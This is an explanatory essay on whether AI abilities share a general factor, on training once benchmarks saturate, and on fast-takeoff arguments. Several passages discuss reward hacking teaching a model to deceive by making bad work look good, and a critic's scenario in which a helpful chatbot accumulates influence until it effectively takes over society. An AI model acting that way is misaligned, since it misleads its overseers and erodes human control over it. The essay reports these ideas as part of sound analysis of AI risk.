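Both kinds of average depend on which abilities are on the list and how much each one counts. GPT-5 earned 97 per cent of the points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 40 per cent for the other seven abilities. Different weights could give it any arithmetic mean from 0 to 100. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and acknowledge that other choices would be reasonable.

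The geometric mean is even more sensitive to how the list divides up abilities. If we combined memory storage and memory retrieval into a single ability, GPT-5 would score 20 per cent on it and would no longer have a zero on the list. Its arithmetic mean would rise only from 57 to 61, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54.

Dividing abilities more finely can sharply lower a score based on geometric means. When Fourati used geometric means within each ability as well as across them, GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning fell from 70 per cent to 19, and for auditory processing from 60 to nearly zero. With a long enough list, almost any person or machine would score zero on something, and a single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. The result is therefore convincing only to the extent that there is a good case for treating every item on the list as essential.

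### What a general factor is

Researchers can use correlations to study abilities without choosing weights in advance. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Psychologists call what the tests have in common the general factor, or *g*, but they still disagree about its cause. Some think it reflects a single capacity, such as the efficiency of the brain, while others think different tests draw on overlapping sets of many smaller abilities.

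Researchers look for a similar factor in AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. Many use principal component analysis. They rescale the scores so that each benchmark has the same average and spread. The first component is the weighted sum of these scores that varies most from one model to another. Its share of the total variance shows how well a single number can summarize all the scores. The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variance as possible.

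If each pair of K benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

The average correlation between human mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50. At a correlation of 0.475, the first component would account for 52 per cent of the variance with twelve tests and 61 per cent with four. Even with four unrelated tests, it would account for 25 per cent, so a high percentage is less impressive when it comes from a small set of benchmarks.

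A general factor describes how models differ from each other, so a single system doesn't have one. It doesn't measure how good the models are. A group of models could all be bad at law and mathematics and still have a strong general factor, if the models that were better at one were also better at the other. A strong factor is therefore not evidence that any of the models has reached AGI.

### Models vary together more than people do

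Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance in scores, compared with the 40 to 50 per cent usually found in people.

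Ilić and Gignac suggest several reasons for this. Models don't get tired, and many of the tests had hundreds of questions, so luck affected the scores less than it does in human testing. The tests were also fairly similar, and none of them measured spatial ability. But similarity can't easily explain the whole difference, because even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60.

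They avoided calling their factor artificial general intelligence. The models may have differed mainly in how much they had already learned, which psychologists would call achievement, rather than in how well they could solve new problems.

A later analysis by Epoch AI found a similar pattern, with a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. A model's coding score therefore predicts its rank in mathematics nearly as well as another mathematics score would.

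Epoch AI uses this agreement to combine 41 benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope a for each benchmark, so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Because the benchmarks share one scale, the index can compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks, provided that other models' results link those benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it excels in its own field.

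### Whether abilities are separating

Krakauer looked for changes over time. His data covered 39 models, released from 2019 to 2025, and 14 benchmarks. Because 58 per cent of the scores were missing, he did most of the analysis on four or five benchmarks, using only the models with scores on all of them. The table below gives the first component's share of the variance among models released in each period.

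| Period | Four benchmarks | Five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3 models) | |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | |

Krakauer thinks all abilities improved together at first because developers used the same method, training larger networks on more text. On this view, developers then began to specialise, for example in programming or long written reasoning, and the abilities became less correlated.

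The decline is based on very few models. Krakauer calls his results provisional and says four models are too few to confirm a second factor. He found no statistically significant second component in the periods he could test. When he analysed all the models together, the first component still explained at least 90 per cent of the variance.

The decline could also have happened without any specialisation. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of a shared ability and something specific to that benchmark, such as luck or an unusual kind of question. If the shared ability has a standard deviation of 10 points and the specific part has one of 3, the correlation between any two benchmarks is

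10² / (10² + 3²) = 0.92

If the weaker models catch up and the standard deviation of the shared ability shrinks to 3 points, the correlation falls to 0.5, and the first component's share on four benchmarks falls from 94 to 63 per cent. The models still share only one ability, but they differ less in how much of it they have. Something like this may have happened in Krakauer's data, where the average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59 to 80 per cent between March 2023 and September 2024, leaving less room for models to differ.

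He also removed the first component and correlated the leftovers, the parts of each model's scores that the component didn't account for. Seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks then had negative correlations, and the average across all ten was −0.24. Krakauer takes this as evidence of trade-offs, in which a model gains one ability at the expense of another. But the first component gave the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so each model's leftovers must add up to nearly zero. A model that does better in mathematics than its overall score predicts has to do worse than predicted somewhere else. Five leftovers with equal spreads would have an average correlation of −0.25 even if there were no trade-offs.

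Newer data doesn't show abilities continuing to separate. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 complete sets of scores on twelve benchmarks from a July 2026 leaderboard. Some sets came from the same model at different reasoning settings. The first component accounted for 79 per cent of the variance, and a standard statistical test supported only one factor. Four benchmarks of paid professional or multi-step computer work did not form a separate factor.

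Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. Three factors gave slightly better predictions than one with simple linear methods, but worse predictions with methods based on decision trees. A single score may therefore leave out something useful, even when it captures most of the variation. Researchers also find different numbers of factors depending on their methods. Earlier studies that Zhu reviews found one, three and eight.

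A strong common factor may also come more from the tests than from the models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that explained 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The paper took this partly as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing, and argued for tests of more distinct and basic abilities.

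### Why scores could rise together without one underlying ability

Mobile phones with the best cameras probably also have the fastest chips and the sharpest screens. Manufacturers work on all the parts at once, so newer and more expensive phones are better in most ways, even though a good camera doesn't make a chip faster. Language models could have a general factor for the same reason.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the common dimension in its data. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work to improve them all because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would be similar in either world.

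Epoch AI found a hint of the contingent world in its second component, which was borderline statistically significant. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which were relatively good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on models that could write software by themselves, and that work apparently didn't make them exceptional at mathematics too.

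Some of the common factor reflects progress over time, but a substantial common factor remains after adjusting for release date. When Krakauer removed the trend in scores with release date, the first component's share of the variation across five benchmarks fell from 90 to 77 per cent. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the differences between models on the main factor. Adjusting for release date reduced that factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation from about 75 to 60 per cent.

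The remaining correlation could still come from size or training data. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general score and its number of weights. In Zhu's newer data, computing power explained little once he had accounted for release date, but he had computing figures for only some of the models. Training data is harder to rule out, because developers use much of the same internet text and rarely publish exactly what they used. A model trained on more of that text would have seen more law, mathematics and programming. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, argue that every benchmark score reflects both a system's capacity and its exposure to the material, in proportions that can't be determined from the score alone.

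Experiments are a better test than correlations of whether one ability governs performance on all tasks. If one does, training a model on some kinds of task should also improve it on very different ones. Training on the 400 environments of *RLVE* produced only a modest gain on other reasoning tests. Epoch AI proposes checking whether models' general scores predict their results on an unusual benchmark that wasn't in their training data. GPT-6 Astra's uneven gains over its predecessor suggest partly separate abilities.

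The answer affects how much work it would take to train a system on best-known answers. In a deep world, training on answers from some fields would improve the system in the others, so developers could leave many fields out. In a contingent world, they would have to collect answers and verifiers for every field in which they wanted the system to do well. They might still build a very capable system, but adding the thousandth field could take as much work as adding the tenth.

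### When every system gets full marks

Suppose five companies each train a system until it matches every best-known answer in the same collection. All five get full marks on every benchmark, so the scores have no variance and the correlations between benchmarks are undefined. Principal component analysis can't find a general factor in these scores, whether the systems share one powerful ability or have memorised every answer separately.

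Correlations between benchmarks can be misleading even before systems reach full marks. If all the systems score between 98 and 100 per cent, the remaining differences may come mostly from luck and mistakes in the answer keys. The correlations would then be weak, and the general factor would seem to disappear just as the systems became best at the tasks. To compare the systems, researchers would need held-out tasks, or tasks such as planning a delivery route through ten thousand towns, where a system can match the best-known answer and still have room to improve.

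## Whether improvement stops once the best-known answers are matched

Once every system gets full marks on a collection of tasks, the collection no longer helps to compare them and may no longer help to train them. The commenter who proposed such a collection on LessWrong in 2023 found this limit reassuring. One task would be to design a better AI, and the AIs built from the winning designs would propose the next round, so progress might be rapid at first. But the commenter expected it to end at a "low superintelligence", smarter than people but not vastly smarter, and compared this to an electronic amplifier that feeds its output back into its input. The amplifier's voltage rises only until it reaches that of the power supply.

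The argument has five steps:

1. A system improves only while training gives it a signal.
2. The signal vanishes once the system has solved all its tasks.
3. People write the tasks and the verifiers.
4. People can't write tasks far beyond their own understanding.
5. So the system stops improving a little above human level.

The training signal runs out even with AI design among the tasks. In the proposal, a design's score is whatever the resulting system scores on the same collection of tasks, so once one design gets full marks, no other can beat it. If designs instead scored higher for reaching full marks with less computation, there would still be room to improve after every other task was solved.

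A commenter with a doctorate in computer science, who wrote the longest reply, agreed that improvement must stop somewhere but saw no reason for it to stop so close to human level.

### When every attempt is right

The second step describes a real problem in current training. Under DeepSeek-AI's formula, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that are all correct. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, measured how much this matters. They collected about 4,300 mathematics problems that a model had already solved in all eight attempts, trained the model only on these, and tested it on eight benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and instruction following. They did this with two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights.

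Ordinary reinforcement learning helped only a little. The researchers then prompted each model to write deliberately wrong solutions and put two of them into every group of eight. By the same formula, each correct solution got an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one got −1.73, which restored the training signal.

| Training on solved problems | Smaller model's average score | Larger model's average score |
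|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Three imaginary failures added | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Two deliberately wrong solutions | 31.5 | 41.2 |

As a control, Yang and colleagues added three imaginary failures to each group, which were rewards of zero with no wrong solutions attached. Each correct solution then got an advantage of about +0.61, almost the same as before, but the larger model barely improved. At least for that model, the benefit came from the content of the mistakes.

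Genuine mistakes don't disappear completely either. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time still makes at least one mistake in about 8 per cent of groups of eight attempts. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) takes the opening of a rare wrong attempt and has the model continue from there, which turns an easy problem into practice at recovering from an error. However, the method also made the models somewhat more likely to stray from correct reasoning.

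It is hard to know how far to trust such methods. *Too Correct to Learn* (2026) reported that one of them, Mixed-CUTS, which makes a model explore more varied solutions, beat ordinary reinforcement learning by about 15 points on the 2025 AIME. When Yang and colleagues tried Mixed-CUTS on a model of the same size, using only solved problems, it scored 10.7 per cent on the same competition, compared with 27.4 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning.

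Many training runs also stop improving well before a perfect score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of small-scale reinforcement learning, describes the plateau as the point where training has reinforced essentially all the successes the base model could produce. Training past that point mostly wastes money. A system might therefore never match all the best-known answers, so the argument could be too optimistic, as well as too pessimistic, about where improvement stops.

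### Learning after the errors have gone

The critic pointed out that a network can keep improving after it has stopped making errors in training. In a phenomenon called grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to get new examples right. This usually depends on a penalty for large weights, which makes the quantity that training minimises

loss = error on the training examples + λ · (sum of the squared weights)

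where λ sets the strength of the penalty. When the error reaches zero, the penalty still pushes the weights towards smaller values. A general method may need smaller weights than a set of memorised answers, so the network can drift from one to the other.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, found that a model can keep improving on other problems after it has mastered the one it is trained on. They trained a small mathematics model on a single problem, about how fast the wind must blow to put a certain pressure on a sail. Within 100 training steps the model was solving it almost every time, but its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. In a run with a different problem, which the model also mastered before step 100, the average rose 9.9 points between steps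 500 and 2,000. Late in training, the model's reasoning about the sail problem turned into gibberish in several languages with a correct calculation mixed in, but its answers to test questions stayed readable.

Training on the other problem raised the model's score on one benchmark from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent, as much as training on 1,209 problems did. The sail problem also helped a great deal, although its answer key gave 12.8 and the correct answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 58 per cent of its attempts and 12.8 in 6 per cent. Training therefore pushed it towards a slightly worse answer to this problem while making it much better at others.

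One problem can't have taught the model that much mathematics. Most of the gain probably came from making better use of abilities it already had, and some came from formatting its answers as expected. When Wang and colleagues trained the model only to vary its output more, with no reward for correct answers, it still gained about 27 points on the same benchmark. They also saw no late improvement when they trained on all 1,209 problems, because the test scores began to fall before the model had mastered the set. A collection of best-known answers would resemble the large set much more than the single problem.

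The proposer replied that a theoretical limit still exists, even if real training runs stop far short of it. That is true, but the argument works only if the limit is close to human level. Full marks show only the minimum a system can do. A high jumper who clears 1.5 metres every time may be able to clear 1.6 metres or 2, and we can't tell which without raising the bar. The critic thought the proposer was overconfident in expecting training to end just above the level of the best people.

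### Setting tasks that nobody can solve

The fourth step does not hold for games. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than anyone using only the rules, which fit on a page, and the score, which a short program can count. The proposer answered that even a perfect game of Go is a different kind of task from organising an invasion of the Earth. On this view, people can write a verifier for superhuman play but not for superhuman ability in the world at large.

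Much then depends on how often people can check work that they couldn't do themselves. Suppose a school has to fit 30 exams into 10 time slots so that no pupil has two at once. There are 10³⁰ ways to assign the slots. A program can check any one of them by going through the 435 pairs of exams and seeing whether two in the same slot share a pupil. The person who writes the program doesn't need to know how to find a timetable that works.

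A claim that 9 slots would be too few is much harder to check, because ruling out one timetable rules out almost none of the others. But reinforcement learning doesn't require proof of that claim, only a score such as the number of clashes.

People can also create a hard task by starting from the answer. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave an example in an August 2026 interview with Patel (*Ryan Greenblatt*). Developers could plant a subtle bug in the code for training a model, then reward another model for finding it. Because the developers know where the bug is, they can easily check the model's answer even if the bug is hard to find.

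Greenblatt and Patel debated whether AI research contains enough checkable tasks for models to learn to do it. Some of the work is clearly checkable. For example, a model could practise training a small network to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, and its score would not be capped at human level. Greenblatt thinks such tasks are in some ways better for training than mathematics, because a researcher trying to halve the training time can measure partial progress, while someone working on a proof often can't tell whether they are close.

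Other parts are slow and expensive to check. Greenblatt thinks decisions about the largest experiments are the hardest to verify, because a company gets only a few tries at its biggest training runs. A method that learns by comparing thousands of attempts can't learn much from three or four. Developers can use smaller runs instead, but a choice that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Taste, a researcher's sense of which experiments are worth running, is also hard to reward, because the benefits of a good choice may appear only years later, after many other decisions have affected the result.

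Patel's example was the discovery of scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as its size and training data grow. They helped companies train better models, but someone first had to decide to look for them, and that decision would not have raised any score at the time. He also thought AI had produced impressive results in mathematics but nothing like the invention of group theory, a foundation of modern algebra. Greenblatt replied that machine learning depends less than mathematics on deep ideas and more on intuitions about practical details, where he sees models improving.

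Where no program can check the work, another model can grade it. But according to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), the grader's competence then limits how good the reward can be. The fourth step is therefore more plausible for research strategy than for timetables.

### Systems that write their own training tasks

The third step described normal practice in 2023, but researchers have since trained models on tasks that no person wrote. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a language model creates its own programming puzzles. It writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. If the program doubles a number and adds 3, for example, an input of 5 gives 13. The model can then practise predicting the output, finding an input that gives 13, or working out the program from examples of its inputs and outputs. The computer rejects programs that won't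 run, could be unsafe or don't give the same result every time.

A model can easily write a puzzle that it can't solve. For example, a program might scramble its input so thoroughly that nobody could work backwards from the output. The difficult part is writing puzzles that teach something. If the model solves a puzzle with probability p, the variance of its reward is

p(1 − p)

The variance of a model's pass-or-fail score on a problem is 0.25 when it succeeds half the time, but only about 0.01 when it succeeds 99 per cent or 1 per cent of the time. A system called R-Zero therefore trains one copy of a model to write problems that another copy can only just solve. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the problem-writer a few human examples and trains the solver only on problems of medium difficulty.

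Some of these systems soon stop improving. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), models learned to use a search engine by answering model-written questions. Their performance peaked within about 50 training steps, and after the second round the results varied with model size. *MM-Zero* (2026) reported no plateau in a model that worked with images. The model's average score rose from 50.7 per cent to 54.1 after three rounds and 56.6 after five, but five rounds are too few to show where the improvement would end.

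*RemoteZero* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images of the Earth from above. With a fixed set of questions, the model had almost stopped improving by the sixth round of training. When the researchers kept doubling the number of questions, it continued to improve. They concluded that the fixed set had caused the plateau. But the extra questions came from an existing collection, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have written them itself.

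*Explorer-Zero* (2026) provides the closest comparison with human-written tasks. Its model explores a simulated environment, such as a set of everyday apps, and turns what it finds into new tasks. Each task has checkpoints, so the model gets partial credit for partial progress. On the app benchmark, the model completed 59.67 per cent of tasks after training on its own tasks, compared with 62.65 per cent after training on human-written ones. Practising on its own tasks first also made later training on human-written tasks more effective.

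Without safeguards, this kind of training can destroy a model's abilities. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), a model had to predict the output of short programs from a puzzle-writer. When the researchers removed the filter that decided which puzzles entered the training set, the system collapsed and didn't recover, whatever reward they used. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes collapse as the default when either the filter or the link between rewards and correct answers fails. *G-Zero* (2026), which extends the approach to open-ended tasks without a verifier, also describes robust filtering as essential.

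These results weaken the third step but don't refute it. People didn't have to write each task, but they did write the programming language, the simulated apps and the filters. The models were also small by 2026 standards, and their scores left plenty of room for improvement. The results therefore don't show whether a system that had already matched the best-known answers could write tasks that would improve it further.

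Patel argued that data from human experts is a bottleneck, citing a report that Google was paying close to 2 billion dollars for Mechanize, which builds training environments. Greenblatt thinks that environments have improved mainly because developers know better which ones to build and use AI to build them. He guessed that leading companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on computing as on data. Patel answered that the economy would stop without oil, even though oil accounts for only 1.5 per cent of GDP.

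### A system that can do its designers' job

When models solve a benchmark, researchers write a harder one, collect new data or change the design of the network. The critic's main objection was that a system as capable as those researchers could do the same, so running out of tasks would be no more of a barrier to it than to them.

The proposer denied that the system could design new tasks on its own. It would have no goals of its own and would remember nothing after each session, so it would design them only if someone asked. The critic replied that people would ask. If the system still couldn't do it, the critic argued, human researchers could achieve something in another three to five years that the system never could, so it wouldn't really be above human level.

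The proposer could accept that a system might match every answer in the collection and still be bad at inventing worthwhile tasks, because that skill is hard to grade. Human researchers could then write harder tasks for it, as they do now, and improvement would continue at the pace of their work. It would stop altogether only if both the system and the researchers ran out of useful tasks.

The proposer did expect the collection to grow in one way. If a factory robot met an unexpected obstacle, such as a new brand of chewing gum, software would add the obstacle to a simulator, and later systems would have to cope with it. This would make them more reliable, but a human-written verifier would still check whether the robot had made the part correctly.

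The argument also included two limits besides tasks, computing power and access to robots, and the proposer expected the tightest of the three to hold the system back. The proposer called these limits "soft barriers" and conceded that an intelligent system could gradually overcome them. The critic thought ten years would be more than enough time, because a chip factory takes about three years to build and companies were already eager to build more. Neither thought hardware would stop improvement permanently.

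### Skills that nobody put in the collection

The proposer expected the system to be bad at deceiving people, because no automatically graded benchmark trains for deception. The critic replied that a chess program can play only chess, but a system trained on many games might well be good at some it had never seen. Language models can already do many things that nobody specifically trained them to do.

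Reward hacking could also teach a model to deceive, even if no task is meant to teach deception, because the model may score higher by making bad work look good. The people who wrote the tasks might not notice.

Models could also gain useful skills that no training task targets. Greenblatt expects models that practise in many unfamiliar environments to become good at learning new jobs quickly. He said a model can already understand a large codebase after an hour about as well as a person would after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who had worked on it for two years. He also pointed out that models have improved greatly since GPT-4 at work that is hard to grade.

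Patel was less convinced that this would extend to running a company or persuading a president. He said the cleverest people he knows aren't very effective in fields they don't understand, and that a brilliant new graduate wouldn't know how to negotiate a deal with Iran. Greenblatt thought someone good at picking up new subjects could do it reasonably well, given time to practise and talk to experts. The more of these skills a system can pick up without specific training, the less the limits of the collection matter.

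### If improvement stopped there anyway

The critic argued that a system limited to near human level would still be unsafe, because it could take over the world within about ten years without inventing any technology beyond human understanding. It would be enough for the system to combine the abilities of the best politicians, programmers and scientists and advise people in a large share of homes.

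In the critic's example, a chatbot with human-level abilities needs no secret plan and just tries to be helpful. Its developer asks it for advice on strategy, and millions of people ask it how to organise their work. It recommends that they use it more, because that would help them. After ten years it has great influence over society, and its developer has the money, data and chips to overcome whatever had limited the chatbot's abilities.

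The proposer objected that there would be no single system to take over. Users would open separate sessions with different models, and these would struggle to coordinate because they shared no memory. The critic was about 75 per cent persuaded that commercial systems would avoid building up memory, but noted that people would want assistants that remembered them. A model that can search the internet can also find reports of what earlier sessions did. Developers have since had strong reasons to add memory, as the effect of OpenAI's memory features on GPT-6 Astra's game scores shows.

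The proposer thought the power would go to the companies and governments that used these systems. Governments that didn't adopt them could lose their independence, because a rival with unlimited drones could occupy a country cheaply and without risking its own soldiers. The critic thought it made little difference whether we attributed such outcomes to the system or to its users.

Hospitals, universities and armies already combine many people's expertise, but their experts take years to train and then have to coordinate with each other. The owner of a system that matched the best-known answers in every field could run another thousand copies as soon as enough computers were available.

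## What this implies for a fast takeoff

A thousand copies of a system that matched every best-known answer could do far more work than one copy, but they would all give the same answers. They might change an economy enormously without producing anything far beyond human level. A fast takeoff would require AI systems to keep finding improvements that make the next one easier to find.

### One jump or a loop

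In the example of the lawyer, the doctor and the engineer, the best individual scored 57 per cent, while combining the best human answer to each question gave 96 per cent. A system that rose from 57 to 96 per cent would have made a big advance, but it couldn't repeat that advance because there would be no better human answers left to match.

The same could happen in AI research. Suppose a company's training method has 20 parts, and for each part some rival has a version that makes training 5 per cent more efficient. A system that knew the best version of every part could combine them and make training about 2.65 times as efficient (1.05²⁰). After that, somebody would have to invent a better version of one of the parts, because the best-known answers include only what people have already found.

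*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses the term "recursive gain" for cases where one system helps build the next, and the new system either needs less work to achieve a similar improvement or achieves more with the same resources. A jump becomes a loop only if this continues from each system to the next. The 2.65-fold gain would start a loop only if the more efficient training led to a system that found new improvements more easily, and that system's successor did too.

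A one-time gain matters much more when AI systems can be copied and run faster. *From AGI to ASI*, whose authors mostly work at Google DeepMind, estimates that better chips and more efficient software cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a research project that needs a billion dollars of computing today would need about 250,000 dollars in six years and less than 1,000 in ten, so a student could afford to try research that only a government can afford now.

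Many copies of an AI might also find new answers by trying more ideas. *From AGI to ASI* lists large groups of cooperating AI systems as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The others are more computing power, a new kind of design, and recursive improvement, and several could happen at once. AI that reaches the best-known answers could therefore lead to superintelligence without a loop of recursive improvement, though probably not within months.

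### Many skills or one method

How quickly a loop could run depends partly on what general ability consists of. If it is the sum of a huge number of separate skills and facts, progress should be gradual because AI has to acquire them bit by bit. If it comes mainly from one central method of learning and reasoning, a single discovery could improve everything at once.

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of blog posts in 2008, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that develops tools that improve each other. It keeps the improvements to itself until it is productive enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

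Hanson thought the closest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood what computers would make possible long before almost anyone else, and he had a skilled team for years. But the tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that the team was missing only a few insights. He thought most tools need thousands of small insights to work well, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

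In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson described intelligence as a collection of many tools, none of them fully general. He pointed out that the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly over time, with the biggest jumps making up only a small part of the total improvement. Hanson also put human-level AI at least a century away, which now looks much too long. Even if the forecast is wrong, that doesn't refute his argument that progress comes mostly from small improvements, because many small improvements can still arrive quickly.

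Some evidence from AI supports him. *From AGI to ASI* attributes most of the gains in software efficiency to many small changes, with only a few breakthroughs. In a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible, 82 separate improvements made training 33 times faster, according to The Decoder. Each improvement increased the speed by about 4 per cent on average.

Yudkowsky explained Engelbart's failure differently, putting most weight on what he called recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself. Better software helped Engelbart's team with some of its work, but the team still did its thinking with the same brains. An AI that redesigned itself would improve the system doing the redesigning. Yudkowsky also argued that such strong feedback would probably either die out or accelerate rapidly, because growth would stay steady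 only if further improvements became harder at just the right rate.

His main evidence that a central method exists is the difference between people and chimpanzees. The two species' brains have much in common, and evolution had little time to change them after the lines separated. Yet people can do chemistry, law and spaceflight, none of which their ancestors had to do. Evolution can't have added each of these skills separately, so it must have produced something that works for all of them.

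Hanson reads the same history as evidence for accumulated content. He thinks several modest changes to the brain made language and culture possible, and that people gained their later abilities through culture. People had modern brains for tens of thousands of years before they built cities, so the brain alone didn't produce spaceflight. But a chimpanzee raised among people doesn't learn chemistry, so the changes to the brain mattered a great deal, even if they were small. A central method may be necessary but take a long time to produce results. The delay might be much shorter for an AI, because a language model's training data already contains much of what people took thousands of years to learn.

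The forum post *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* goes further and treats general intelligence as something a system either has or lacks. It compares this to a basic result about computers. A machine with a small set of the right operations can compute anything that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, but not if the set falls even slightly short.

The post argues that language models lack general intelligence and rely on a vast store of ready-made routines with blanks to fill in. If a prompt defines "vulpnftj" as −1, for example, a model can work out that 3 + vulpnftj is 2, although it has probably never seen the word. It has a routine for named quantities and puts the new name in the blank. On this view, it can't create a new routine without more training. If developers found the missing mechanism for general intelligence, they might add it to a system with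 far more computing power than the mechanism needed, and the result could be well beyond human level almost at once.

The experiments with artificial tasks suggest that the two pictures are less separate than this. In the regression experiment, the network learned a general method by training on enough tasks, though only for one narrow family of problems. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games is also hard to explain by stored routines alone, unless it had practised on very similar games. The common factor across benchmarks doesn't help to decide between the two pictures, because companies work on many separate skills at the same time.

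### A loop without a single self-improving machine

Even if general ability is a sum of many skills, each generation of AI could still help build a better one. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described "comprehensive AI services", in which separate systems do limited jobs such as translating documents, designing chips and testing code. Some of them develop new services, including better AI. Together, the systems could do whatever a general-purpose machine could, and AI research could become steadily more automated without any one system rewriting itself.

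This fits a collection of best-known answers well, because developers could train a separate system for each field. In practice, they have mostly trained one model to do many jobs, but they often run many copies of it with different tools and instructions, which looks much like a set of services. For takeoff speed, the important part of Drexler's argument is that a loop could run through a whole industry, with one company's improvements becoming another's tools. Hanson's community of tool builders would then be part of the loop, and it might speed up as AI systems joined it.

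Christiano argued for a continuous takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at AI research, someone will build a slightly worse one. People will use it if it is worth using, so AI will already be speeding up research and the economy by the time the better one arrives. He thinks the jump from chimpanzees to people is a poor guide to AI progress because evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology, so it could leave a large and easy improvement unused for millions of years. Companies that look for such improvements every day are less likely to miss one.

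Yudkowsky answered that a system can have nearly all the technology it needs and still have little effect. Chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has, but they haven't travelled even a tenth of the way to the Moon. An aircraft with 95 per cent of the lift it needs stays on the ground. He also expected regulation and slow adoption to limit AI's effect on GDP until very late, in which case economic growth would give little warning.

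So far, AI researchers have adopted AI gradually, as Christiano expected. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff wrote their own code from 2021 to 2023, then began copying short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit entire files. Each stage was useful before the next began. Yudkowsky could still be right about a later stage, since a series of small improvements may end with one that lets AI research continue without people.

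Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, accepts much of the case for gradual progress in language models but still expects a sharp takeoff. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that language models get their abilities mostly by imitating people, who had already worked out what to write. He expects them to be replaced by a different kind of system that learns more as a brain does and works things out for itself. He thinks the brain's basic learning method is fairly simple, but that nobody has reproduced it yet. Once someone does, very little further research might turn an unimpressive prototype into a system far beyond human level.

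If Byrnes is right, training on best-known answers won't cause a fast takeoff directly, and we can learn little about when one might happen from the slow improvement of systems trained that way. Those systems could still help researchers find the method he has in mind. But language models depend less on imitation than they used to, because reinforcement learning now makes up more of their training. Byrnes can reply that reinforcement learning still starts from a model that learned to reason by copying people. His prediction is hard to test in advance because it concerns a system that doesn't exist yet.

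### When each doubling comes sooner

We can describe the speed of a loop without settling what intelligence is. Let S be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling S gives the same results with half the computing power. Let R be the amount of research effort. A standard model of innovation, which the economist Charles Jones developed in the 1990s and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI, says that

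increase in S per year = R^λ · S^(1−β)

The formula leaves out a constant. The number λ is the return to research effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling effort makes progress about 52 per cent faster, because some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The number β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same, each doubling of S lowers its percentage growth rate by about 29 per cent.

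With a fixed number of human researchers, growth keeps slowing down. Most industries, from farming to computer chips, work this way and grow steadily only by putting more and more effort into research.

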